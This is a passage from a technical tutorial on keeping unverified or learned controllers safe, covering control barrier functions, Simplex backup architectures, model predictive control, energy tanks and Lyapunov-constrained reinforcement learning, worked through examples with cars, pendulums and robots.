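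The converse guarantees only that, for each safe feedback on a compact set, some α admits its commands. The engineer has to choose one α beforehand, and that choice may prevent the optimiser from using commands that would have been safe.

### How α sets the exposure

With α(h) = γh, the condition on our car at 18 m/s is

a ≤ (γh − 8)/1.8

With γ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit at a gap of 150 m is 61 m/s², which no car could reach, so the rule has no effect. At 40 m, h is 7.6 and the car must brake at about 0.2 m/s². At 32.4 m, the edge where h is zero, it must brake at 4.4 m/s², as under the old rule.

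We need a range of possible accelerations to calculate optimiser exposure from these limits, so suppose U runs from −6 to 4 m/s². The middle columns below give the exposure at 18 m/s for three gaps, any of which could occur if another car has just pulled in ahead. The last two columns describe a car that approaches from far behind at 18 m/s and always brakes as little and as late as the rule allows.

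| Rule | Exposure at 150 m | At 60 m | At 40 m | Gap when braking starts | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dh/dt ≥ 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | any gap | 4.4 m/s² |
| γ = 0.1 per second | 81% | 31% | 20% | 112 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| γ = 1 per second | 100% | 100% | 58% | 40 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| γ = 5 per second | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34 m | 3.4 m/s² |

A larger γ gives the optimiser more freedom for longer, but the car then has to brake harder at the end. A small γ produces a gentle approach that starts very early. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a critical review of the CBF literature, describes the same trade-off. A steep α lets the robot approach the boundary quickly, but the command needed to stop it may then lie outside U. With a shallow α, the robot may stay away from obstacles even when it could approach them safely.

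All four rules protect the same safe set, so the optimiser's freedom depends on γ as well as on the set being protected. If the inputs have no limits and u always affects dh/dt, every class K function is compatible with h, according to *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025), so the engineer can choose α by preference. Real brakes have limits, and the choice of α can then determine whether h is a valid CBF.

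### Adding a goal

A CBF keeps the car at a safe distance but doesn't make it go anywhere. In the 2016 paper, the driver's desired speed is 22 m/s, so one possible CLF is V = (v − 22)². At 18 m/s, V is 16 and dV/dt is −8a. If V must fall at a rate of at least V, the car has to accelerate at 2 m/s² or more. The CBF allows this at a gap of 150 m. At 40 m, the CBF with γ = 1 requires slight braking, so no command satisfies both conditions.

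Ames and colleagues resolve the conflict with a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic cost subject to linear inequalities. In its general form, the controller picks u and an extra number δ at each state to minimise

½ uᵀH(x)u + pδ²

subject to

L_fV + L_gV u ≤ −γ(V) + δ
L_fh + L_gh u ≥ −α(h)

where H(x) is a positive definite matrix that sets the cost of each input, p is a positive weight, and γ(V) is the CLF's required rate of decrease. The number δ measures how far the controller falls short of that rate. It appears in the first inequality but not in the second, so progress is negotiable and safety is not.

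Suppose the program for the car minimises a² + 100δ². At 150 m it gives an acceleration of almost exactly 2 m/s², with δ close to zero. At 40 m it gives a = −0.22 and δ = 17.8, so V rises for the moment and the car moves further from its target speed. Raising the weight on δ from 100 to a million would not change this result, because no weight on δ can loosen the second inequality. If the safety condition had its own slack variable, a large enough weight on δ could lead the program to violate that condition.

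Relaxing one of the two inequalities also has a practical purpose. With δ fixed at zero, the program at 40 m has no solution, so the controller would have no command to send. With δ free, any u can satisfy the first inequality, so a solution exists whenever K(x) for the CBF is not empty. Ames and colleagues prove that the chosen u is also locally Lipschitz inside the safe set if V, the barrier and the other functions in the program are smooth enough and the input always affects the barrier. Their proof does not cover programs that also include actuator limits.

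The program differs from an earlier design by Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2014), which builds safety and convergence into a single feedback law and offers no law when the two conflict. Because the program relaxes the CLF condition, it no longer guarantees convergence. While our car stays behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the right outcome is for it to settle at 10 m/s, with V staying at 144, instead of reaching 22 m/s, and this is what happens.

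These programs are small enough to solve many times a second. Engineers had already run CLF versions at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. If the program instead minimises the distance from another controller's command, it becomes a safety filter.

### When the limit is on position

In the headway rule, h contains the car's speed, so the acceleration appears in dh/dt. But many safety limits concern only position. If the rule is that the gap must stay above 5 m, then h = D − 5 and dh/dt = 10 − v, which doesn't contain the input, acceleration. The same happened with the pendulum's angle limit.

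Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, start from this kind of gap constraint. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it along the motion before the input appears. It is 1 for the headway rule and 2 for the plain gap, because d²h/dt² = −a. Their remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice. First define

ψ = dh/dt + α1(h)

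and then require

dψ/dt ≥ −α2(ψ)

where α1 and α2 are class K functions. The input appears in dψ/dt, so the controller can enforce this second condition. The comparison argument shows that ψ stays non-negative if it starts that way. That means dh/dt ≥ −α1(h), and the same argument then shows that h stays non-negative too. For higher relative degrees the chain simply gets longer. Xiao and Belta call the result a high-order control barrier function.

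With α1(h) = p1h and α2(ψ) = p2ψ, the function is an exponential CBF, a special case that other researchers had introduced earlier. The condition on the car becomes

a ≤ (p1 + p2)(10 − v) + p1p2(D − 5)

With both rates at 1 per second and the car at 18 m/s, the acceleration limit is 19 m/s² at a gap of 40 m, which doesn't restrict the car in practice. At a gap of 20 m, the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

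The survey by Ames and colleagues treats the choice of p1 and p2 as pole placement, a standard technique for setting how quickly a linear system responds. Both rates must be real and positive. A complex pair would make the lower bound on h oscillate, possibly below zero.

As *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) emphasises, the guarantee is that the controller keeps the machine in the set where both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, not in the whole of the original safe set. For longer chains, every function in the chain must be non-negative, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes. For the car, ψ ≥ 0 means that the closing speed is at most p1 times the distance left before the gap limit. At 18 m/s with a gap of 10 m, the car is still 5 m from the limit but closing at 8 m/s. If p1 is 1, ψ is 5 − 8 = −3, so the guarantee does not apply.

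An engineer can bring this state under the guarantee by raising p1 to at least 8/5, or 1.6 per second. At exactly 1.6, ψ is zero and the car must brake at 12.8 m/s², which is more than most road tyres can provide. No choice of α1 helps a car that is already on the limit and still closing. Xiao and Belta suggest multiplying the class K functions by adjustable penalties to reduce conflicts with the actuators' limits. They compared square-root, linear and quadratic functions in simulation and found that the results depended heavily on which function they used.

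The method also requires the input to have an effect throughout the safe set. This can fail for the pendulum even when the motor has unlimited torque. Suppose the bob must not rise above its height at 45 degrees, and let h = cos θ − cos 45°. In the second derivative of h, the torque is multiplied by −sin θ, which is zero at the bottom of the swing. There, dh/dt is also zero, ψ is positive at any speed, and d²h/dt² = −ω², so the condition requires ω² to be at most a fixed number that depends on α1 and α2. A fast enough pendulum violates the condition for any choice of α1 and α2, so h is not a high-order CBF. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives another example where the input loses its effect at one value of the state and no choice of class K functions works.

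The pendulum's angle limit is reasonable, but the formula that expresses it is faulty. The functions 45° − θ and 45° + θ together describe the same range of angles, and the torque appears in the second derivative of each at every state. If both use the same linear rates, some torque always satisfies both conditions at once, provided the motor can deliver it.

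## How is the constraint placed between an unverified controller and the machine?

A safety filter between the nominal controller and the actuators can enforce the condition on commands. It either corrects an unacceptable command or discards it and lets a backup controller act. If the nominal controller is a planner, engineers can instead write the condition into the planning problem. A third design limits the store of energy available to the controller without restricting how the controller uses it. These designs differ in how much software must be trusted and in what the machine does when a computation crashes or runs late.

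### Correcting the command

Suppose the nominal controller proposes a command k, and the filter must send a command that satisfies the barrier condition L_fh + L_gh u ≥ −α(h). The least intrusive choice is the admissible command closest to k:

minimise ½‖u − k‖² subject to L_fh + L_gh u ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program. Ames and colleagues point out that it has a closed-form solution when there is one constraint and the inputs have no limits. To find it, let

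r = L_fh + L_gh k + α(h)

which is the margin by which k meets the condition. If r is zero or positive, the filter sends k unchanged. If r is negative, k lies outside the admissible half-space, and the nearest admissible point is straight across on the boundary. The correction therefore points along L_gh, so u = k + λ(L_gh)ᵀ for some number λ. On the boundary the condition holds with equality, which gives r + λ‖L_gh‖² = 0 and hence

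u = k − r(L_gh)ᵀ/‖L_gh‖²

For the rule that V must not rise, the same argument gives u = k − s(L_gV)ᵀ/‖L_gV‖² when s is positive, where s = L_fV + L_gV k is the rate at which V would change under k. Otherwise, u = k.

A puck of unit mass slides on an air table, with one thruster for each direction. Its kinetic energy is V = ½‖v‖², so dV/dt = v·u. At velocity v = (0.6, 0.8), the controller outputs a thrust u = (1, 0.5), which would raise V at a rate of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The puck's speed is 1, so the part of the thrust along its motion is 1 × (0.6, 0.8). The filter subtracts this part and sends the sideways remainder, (0.4, −0.3), which turns the puck without speeding it up.

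The closed form can fail when the thrusters have limits. Suppose each can deliver between −1 and 1, and the controller proposes (−1, 1). The formula gives (−1.12, 0.84), which the first thruster cannot produce. If the hardware cuts −1.12 to −1, dV/dt is 0.072, so the energy rises. A quadratic program that includes the limits gives (−1, 0.75), which keeps the energy constant.

Engineers can buy such filters ready-made. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* describes blocks for the engineering software Simulink that solve a quadratic program at every step, including the actuator limits. The documentation warns that the corrected system may lose properties of the original controller, such as its stability margins, and tells users to verify the combination.

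The filter passes any command in K(x) that the optimiser proposes unchanged. If the optimiser proposes a command outside K(x), the filter instead sends one on the boundary, where the condition only just holds. If the optimiser always proposes commands that would speed up the puck, the puck's speed therefore stays constant.

The guarantee depends on the function h or V, the model, the measurement of the state and the solver. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, adds that at every state in the protected set, some command must satisfy all the constraints. If the solver crashes or misses its deadline, the actuators typically hold their last command, which was admissible at an earlier state but may no longer be.

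One way to have a substitute ready is to build h from a known emergency manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine began the manoeuvre at once. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, and the manoeuvre's own command is always admissible. Suppose our car at 18 m/s, behind one doing a steady 10 m/s, must keep a gap of 5 m and can brake at 6 m/s². Braking down to 10 m/s uses up 8²/12, or 5.3 m, so

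h = D − 5 − (v − 10)²/12

for speeds above 10 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves this h unchanged, so it satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set. A filter whose solver has failed can apply the brakes without solving anything.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, relies on a backup controller from the start. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory manager who refuses to install a proven process improvement because the last change to the control software stopped production. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old software outvotes the new, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new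 version makes the plant fail.

Simplex instead runs a complex, unverified controller alongside a simple, verified one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. An unverified fast program may rearrange a list but not alter its items, and a verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

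It is harder to determine whether a control command is correct, but Simplex does not require this. According to Sha, it is enough to check that the command would leave the machine within the backup controller's stability margin. A Lyapunov function V for the machine under its backup controller supplies such a margin. As long as V is at or below a chosen level c, the backup can take over and V will fall from there. The complex controller may therefore issue any command that keeps V at or below c, even one that raises V.

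*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. A mass on a rail has position x1 and velocity x2, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and the motor sets its acceleration u. The backup is u = −x1 − x2, with

V = 1.2x1² + 0.2x1x2 + 1.1x2²

Under the backup, dV/dt = −0.2x1² − 2x2², which is negative everywhere except at the centre. The ellipse V ≤ 1 lies inside both limits, with x1 never beyond 0.92 and x2 never beyond 0.96.

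Suppose u can range from −2 to 2 and the controller updates every 0.1 units of time. At (0.6, 0.5), V is 0.77. Before passing a command, the filter predicts the next state and checks whether V would be at most 1. A command of 1 would bring V to 0.99, so the filter passes it. A command of 2 would bring V to 1.15, so the backup acts instead and sends −1.1. The largest command that passes is just under 1.07, which makes the exposure 77 per cent. A rule that V must not rise would require u ≤ −0.63 at the same state, which would reduce the exposure to 34 per cent.

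This check works because V also falls over a full step when the motor holds the backup's command constant. The next sampled state is therefore inside the ellipse whether the filter accepts or rejects the proposal.

An older way to decide when to switch does not use the proposed command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switching whenever the state is outside the smaller region. Inside our ellipse the speed is below 0.96 and the acceleration is at most 2, so the state moves at most 0.22 per step. Removing a strip of that width from the edge leaves the unverified controller about 58 per cent of the ellipse's area, a large loss that comes from not checking the command.

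The filter switches abruptly. At (0.6, 0.5) it passes a request for 1.06 unchanged but replaces a request for 1.07 with −1.1. If the filter hands control back as soon as it can, and the optimiser always requests 2, control of the motor will alternate between the optimiser and the backup near the edge of the ellipse. This chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched filter avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or an operator's approval.

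Another remedy is to blend the two commands. In *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025) compute an ellipsoid and a backup feedback together, then mix in more of the backup as the state approaches the ellipsoid's boundary. The motor command then changes smoothly, but the filter also alters safe requests. If the backup's weight at (0.6, 0.5) equalled V, the filter would change a request for 1 to −0.61, while the plain switch would pass it unchanged.

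### What Simplex depends on

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) counts excessive delays and memory exhaustion as software failures, along with wrong commands, and the Simplex backup controller takes over in each case. The machine stays inside the level set even if the complex controller crashes completely.

The backup and the switching logic, however, must never be late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that both must run correctly in every control cycle, and that the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes either one. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple components. The trusted code may be only a few lines long, but it depends on a trustworthy processor, clock and operating system.

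The level set is valid only for the machine as modelled. Wang and colleagues therefore add a verified monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model, for instance because a damaged wheel adds friction. When this estimate passes a threshold, control switches to a robust backup controller designed to cope with the damage, even if the state is well inside the set.

The condition V ≤ c also does not specify how soon the backup will bring the machine back to normal. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing backup designs for having no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

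Engineers also want a larger set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a fixed Lyapunov ellipsoid takes little computation to check but is conservative for nonlinear machines. For example, V is 1.08 at (0.95, 0), so our filter would not let the mass go there, even though the backup would bring it back safely.

A filter can recover such states by simulating the backup while the machine runs. It accepts a command if the simulated backup, starting from the predicted next state, reaches a small trusted set within a fixed time without breaking a limit. This takes more computing, and longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

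With simulation, even the backup need not be verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains that a black box, such as a neural network, can propose an escape path for a monitor to check. If the black box fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check until it reaches the trusted set.

### Constraining the planner

Model predictive control (MPC) works with stored plans too. At each step the planner computes a sequence of inputs that minimises the total predicted cost, sends the first input, and plans again from the new state. Like the exact cost-to-go, the cost of the best plan can serve as a Lyapunov function, but for most nonlinear machines nobody can guarantee that a solver will find that plan in time.

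Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) showed that a plan can ensure stability without being the best one, provided it satisfies the constraints and has a sufficiently lower objective value than the previous plan. This result is known as "feasibility implies stability".

Consider a cart whose position changes by u at each step, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1. A plan has three inputs and must end at x = 0, where the cart can stay at no cost. Each step costs x² + u². The cart starts at x = 2, and an optimiser whose objective is to keep it there as long as possible proposes (0, −1, −1). This plan costs 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, while the best plan costs 6.67. The controller still accepts it because it ends at zero, and sends the first input, 0.

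The cart is still at 2, but the controller now has a plan left over from the previous step. Dropping the input already used and adding a zero at the end gives (−1, −1, 0). This shifted plan costs 7, which is the old cost of 11 minus the 4 incurred during the first step. The controller accepts a new plan only if it costs no more than 7. If the optimiser returns (0, −1, −1) again, the controller rejects it because it still costs 11.

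At the first step, any u from −1 to 0 could begin an acceptable plan, so the exposure is 50 per cent. At the second step the cart has not moved, but every plan that costs at most 7 begins with u at or below −0.82, so the exposure falls to 9 per cent. The potential is now the cost of the stored plan, so it depends on the controller's memory as well as the state.

Every step lowers the stored cost by at least the cost of that step, and the stored cost is never negative. The sum of x² + u² over all future steps is therefore at most 11, whatever the optimiser's objective, so x must converge to zero.

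For stability in Lyapunov's sense, the controller must also require plans to be small when the state is close to the target. Otherwise, a cart that starts at zero could begin with the plan (1, −1, 0), which leaves the target and comes back.

The general argument uses a terminal set around the target instead of a single point. A simple verified controller must keep the machine in that set and reduce a terminal cost at each step by at least the running cost. This controller supplies the last input of the shifted plan.

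Here the search does not have to be trusted, so a numerical solver or a neural network could propose the plan. The controller only has to simulate that plan, check the constraints and add up the costs. It also needs an acceptable plan at the start. If the search crashes or runs out of time, the shifted plan is already in memory. As long as the model is accurate, the controller can follow that plan to its end and then hand over to the terminal controller.

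Lyapunov-based MPC puts the restriction on the first input instead of on the plan's cost. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V and a verified feedback k_b, and the planner's first input must lower V at least as fast as k_b would:

L_gV(x) u ≤ L_gV(x) k_b(x)

L_fV appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. For the mass on the rail, with its backup as k_b, this requires u ≤ −1.1 at (0.6, 0.5). The exposure is 22.5 per cent, much less than under Simplex, but V now falls continually, whereas Simplex lets the optimiser keep the mass away from the centre indefinitely. If the planner fails, the controller sends k_b(x), which always satisfies the inequality.

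A predictive safety filter applies the same planning method to a command from another source. It searches for a plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed command and whose remaining inputs take the machine safely into a terminal set. If the plan's first input matches the command exactly, the command passes unaltered. If the search fails, the filter continues with the next step of the previous plan. The filter doesn't require a cost to fall, so it keeps the machine safe but doesn't ensure that it makes progress on its task. Searching over many plans lets more commands through than simulating a single backup, but takes more computation.

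### When the optimiser never finishes

With the cost test, a controller that stops the solver early may have to discard a useful improvement, because common solvers violate the constraints at intermediate stages and satisfy them only near the end. Many fast controllers skip the test and run a single solver iteration at each step, send the result, and continue from that result at the next step.

Zanelli, Tran-Dinh and Diehl (2020), in *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics*, analyse this practice by treating the solver as a second dynamical system coupled to the machine. The combined state is (x, z), where z is the solver's current approximate solution. Suppose each iteration multiplies the solver's error e by at most κ < 1, and the exact solution moves by at most σ times as far as the machine's state does. If the machine moves a distance Δ between iterations, then

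new e ≤ κ(e + σΔ)

With κ = 0.5, σ = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the bound on the error settles at 0.2. If the controller runs twice as often, the machine moves about half as far between iterations and the bound halves to 0.1. But the machine's own Lyapunov function falls only if the error is small enough, and the error shrinks only if the machine moves slowly enough. Zanelli and colleagues construct a single Lyapunov function for the machine and controller together and show that the combined system is asymptotically stable near the target when the sampling time is short enough.

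The proof accepts unfinished solutions without any check on their cost, but it relies on strong assumptions about the optimiser. The exact solution must stabilise the machine and vary smoothly with the state, and each iteration must reduce the error. Using the optimal cost as the machine's Lyapunov function also requires assuming that the solver is tracking the global optimum, which the paper acknowledges is a somewhat unresolved point. The result suits a well-understood numerical solver that has too little time to finish. It offers no protection against an unanalysed learned policy, because there is no reason to expect such a policy to reduce any error.

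### Giving the controller an energy budget

The cart's initial plan worked like a budget of 11 that the optimiser could spend but not exceed. Energy tanks apply the same idea to physical energy, mostly in robots that touch people or unfamiliar objects. A machine is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that has come in from outside:

V(t) ≤ V(0) + ∫F·v dt

where F is the external force and v is the velocity at the point of contact. Passivity matters because connecting two passive systems gives another passive system. If a robot is passive and the object it touches is too, the pair cannot generate energy and oscillate ever more violently, even if the robot has no model of the object.

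A motor can break this inequality by adding energy. The energy rule prevents this by never letting it push along the motion, but then a robot cannot lift anything. A tank relaxes the rule. It is a number E in the controller's memory, and whatever energy the motor gives the machine comes out of it. For the unit mass on a spring, where dV/dt = x2u, the tank obeys

dE/dt = −x2u

so V + E stays constant. Braking makes x2u negative and refills the tank. Friction can only lower the total, and only an outside push can raise it. When the tank is empty, the motor may brake but not push along the motion.

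Suppose the mass starts at rest at x1 = 1, where V is 0.5, with 1.5 units of energy in the tank. An optimiser set to produce large swings applies full force, u = −1, as the mass moves towards the centre. Each unit of distance uses one unit of energy, so the tank is empty at x1 = −0.5. The mass then coasts to x1 = −2 and can never go further. Without the tank's limit it would have reached −3 on this swing, and under the plain energy rule it could not have gone past −1.

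Here V has risen from 0.5 to 2, so the non-increasing potential is V + E rather than V. The tank can therefore allow repetitive jobs that a fixed CLF rules out. A robot can speed up, recover the energy as it brakes and speed up again, as long as the tank can cover the energy lost to friction. If friction takes 0.1 units per cycle, 1.5 units last 15 cycles. After that someone has to refill the tank, and engineers must also trust whatever decides on refills.

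The initial level is also a compromise, because a low one may stop the robot in the middle of a job and a high one allows a hard impact. The tank does not limit how fast the robot uses energy, so a strong motor can use all of it in one burst. Designers can add a power limit, and a ceiling on E so that long periods of braking do not build up a dangerous reserve.

Tracking the energy in the tank requires only the motor's force and the distance moved, not a model of the machine's mass, springs or surroundings. If the motor holds a force u between updates, the energy it delivers is exactly u times the change in position, which a position sensor measures. When the optimiser is late, the motor keeps applying the old force, and the energy it delivers is still deducted from the tank until none is left. The recorded energy level lags by one update, so the controller should cut the motor off slightly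 before the tank is empty. In the example, the speed cannot exceed 2, so with updates every 0.01 units of time and a force of at most 1, a reserve of 0.02 is enough.

When a machine has several motors, the controller can use projection to decide which part of a command to keep once the tank is empty. A passivity filter of this kind corrected the puck's command by removing the thrust along its motion and keeping the rest. MathWorks' *Assurance Mechanisms* lists a Simulink block that modifies commands to keep a system passive, and gives vibration control in a flexible beam as one application.

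| Design | What it limits | What engineers must trust | What the optimiser may still choose | If a computation fails or is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | The rate of change of V or h | Model, state measurement, V or h, and the solver | Any command in K(x); others go to the nearest point in it | No corrected command, unless a known admissible one is ready |
| Simplex | The level of V | Model, state measurement, backup, switching logic, and the hardware and operating system under them | Any command that keeps the state in the level set, even if V rises | The backup replaces a failed optimiser; failure of the backup or switch removes the guarantee |
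| MPC with a cost test | The cost of the stored plan | Model, state measurement, plan checker and terminal controller | Any plan that meets the constraints and lowers the cost enough | The previous plan continues, shifted by one step |
| Energy tank | V + E, apart from outside exchange | Measurements of force and motion, tank accounting, cut-off and refill rule | Any command while energy remains; afterwards only commands that add none | The last force continues until the tank reaches its reserve |

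## What changes when a learning algorithm trains under the constraint?

A reinforcement learner tries random commands to learn their effects, and its policy keeps changing as it collects experience. A condition on each command applies during training too. But the learner also adapts to the condition, which affects the states it visits, the data it learns from and the behaviour that earns it reward.

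### A learner that can only lower the potential

*Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) developed this into a general method in which every action available to the learner lowers a chosen potential.

The first task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it using a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the motor has to add energy over several swings. On the energy scale used earlier, it must raise the pendulum's energy E from 0 to 2. The potential is the shortfall, V = 2 − E, which falls when the motor pushes in the direction of motion. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum drifts up to the top.

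Once a second, the learner picks one of two control laws, which apply full or half torque in the direction of motion. Each law halves its torque near the angles where the motor would otherwise balance gravity and stall the pendulum. Perkins and Barto prove that either choice lowers V by at least a fixed amount Δ, so the pendulum reaches the target energy within V/Δ steps (rounded up).

The study compared this learner with three that had more freedom, training each in simulation for 25 runs of 20,000 trials. A trial ended after 900 steps if the pendulum had not reached the top.

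| Actions available | Successes in first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws that always add energy | 100% | 25 s | 21.0 s | 35 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96% | 71 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques only | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing law, with no automatic switch-off | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

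The second learner had the same energy-adding laws as the first but did not have to use them. During training it took a random action 10 per cent of the time, which guaranteed that it would eventually reach the top. The tests had no random actions, so the guarantee no longer applied. A policy could push in one direction forever, and some kept doing so until time ran out.

The restricted learner ended up 12 per cent slower than the least restricted one. The rule that the potential function V must never rise forbids a faster strategy, which is to brake near the end of each swing. Braking loses a little energy but turns the pendulum round sooner, giving it more time at high speed, when the motor adds energy fastest.

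A simulated arm with three joints gave similar results. The restricted learner had a final test cost of 320, compared with 284 for the unrestricted one, but its highest cost in a single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510. During training, when both learners took random actions, the restricted learner still had a lower cost at the end (353 compared with 442) because its random actions did less harm.

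Perkins and Barto had exact models of these machines. They acknowledge that with such a model the learner can train in simulation, where unsafe exploration does no damage.

### Three conditions with the same name

Researchers now use "Lyapunov constraint" for at least three conditions, and the guarantees differ. Perkins and Barto's condition applies at every step outside the target set:

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ V(x_t) − Δ

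If the model is correct, this holds on every run, during and after training, as long as the restriction on actions stays in place. With Δ = 0, the restriction becomes the non-increase condition, which does not guarantee that the machine reaches the target.

Random disturbances can make a certain decrease impossible. One alternative, which Perkins and Barto leave to future work, is to require that V not rise on average at each state:

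E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ V(x_t)

If V is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most V(x_0)/c. A machine that starts at V = 1 has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching V = 10. This is weaker than a bound that holds with certainty, but it still applies from every state.

The second kind of constraint averages over the states that the learner has visited. Averaging the plain change in V over a run gives very little, because the intermediate values cancel:

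(1/N) Σ [V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)] = [V(x_N) − V(x_0)]/N

If V goes from 1 to 50 and back to 1, the average change is zero. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *LC-SAC*, avoid this cancellation by counting only the rises. Their simpler version requires

(1/|B|) Σ max(V(x′) − V(x) + ηV(x), 0) ≤ ζ

where B is a batch of recorded states, x′ is the predicted next state, η sets a required rate of decrease and ζ is a small tolerance. In a batch of 256 states, one state can still have a violation of 256ζ if the others have none. Their main version averages only the worst quarter of the batch, which reduces this to 64ζ. During training, both versions are targets that the learner may miss. Afterwards, even if it meets the target, neither version guarantees anything about a state outside the batch.

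Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function for a different purpose. They work with constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy has to minimise one cost while keeping the expected total of a second cost, such as damage, within a budget d0. If d(x) is the damage at state x, they look for a non-negative function L with

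d(x) + E[L(x′) | x] ≤ L(x) and L(x0) ≤ d0

where x′ is the next state under the policy and L is zero once the task ends. Applying the first inequality at each successive step gives

L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[L(x1)] ≥ d(x0) + E[d(x1)] + E[L(x2)] ≥ …

so the expected total damage is at most L(x0), and therefore at most d0. The stored plan's cost in model predictive control behaved similarly, but here the fall at each step is only an average.

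To find L, Chow and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the budget and divide the unused part across the steps of a run. Suppose the budget is 1 and the starting policy expects 0.4 units of damage over a run that lasts 20 steps on average. That leaves 0.6, or 0.03 per step. At each state, the new policy may choose actions that raise the expected remaining damage, as measured by L, by at most 0.03 compared with the old policy's choice. The new policy also meets the budget, so it can serve as the starting point for the next update.

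Every policy in the sequence therefore meets the budget in expectation, during training as well as at the end. The proof requires a known model with a finite number of states. Because the budget limits only average damage, it allows rare disasters. A policy that causes no damage on 99 runs and 100 units on the next meets a budget of 1 unit per run.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous commands. Neural networks estimate the costs, and one version projects each command onto the admissible half-space using the same kind of formula as a safety filter. In simulated running and gathering tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the second cost below its limit. In simulated robot navigation, where this cost was the impact energy of collisions, it was still above the limit of 100 at the end of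 training for every method. The paper attributes this to approximation errors, randomness and too strict a limit.

The researchers then ran one of the policies on a real wheeled Fetch robot for 500 metres in an office. The robot avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. Chow and colleagues wrote in the original abstract that the learner would act only through "safe policies", but changed this to "near-safe policies" in the published version.

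### Filter, penalty or reward term

A designer can impose a Lyapunov condition on a learner with a filter or by changing the objective. A Lagrangian penalty subtracts λ times the violation from the learner's reward and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← λ + β(violation − ζ), but never below zero

Here β is a small step size, and λ rises while the violation exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, whereas a reward term has a fixed weight.

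Suppose a command that raises V by 1 earns 10 units of extra reward. A filter blocks it from the first trial. With a penalty weighted by λ, the command still increases net reward when λ is 5, and reduces it only once λ passes 10. By then, the machine may have carried out the command many times. With a reward term whose weight is fixed at 5, the command always increases net reward.

Potential-based shaping, a common type of reward term, cannot act as a constraint at any weight. It adds w(V(x_t) − γV(x_{t+1})) to the reward at each step, where w is the weight and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a long run the discounted terms cancel, leaving wV(x_0) and a negligible remainder as long as V stays bounded. This total is the same for every policy, so shaping may help or hinder learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

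*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter with the alternatives on simulated machines. Each policy chose a command and how long to hold it. Longer holds, which save computation and communication, earned more reward. The filter predicted a safety-critical quantity, such as the tilt angle, at the end of the hold. If the prediction exceeded a threshold, a backup controller took over with the shortest hold. Each override reduced the learner's reward by 100. The learner was also rewarded for lowering V throughout.

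V was used to check the backup, not to trigger the filter. The backup never raises V on linearised models of the three smaller machines, as long as its command stays within the actuators' limits.

To see what the override and its penalty contributed, the researchers ran an ablation that disabled both but kept the Lyapunov reward. The average hold fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's measure of position error also tripled. The Lyapunov reward alone did not reproduce the effect of the filter. Because the experiment removed the override and the 100-unit penalty together, it cannot show which of them mattered.

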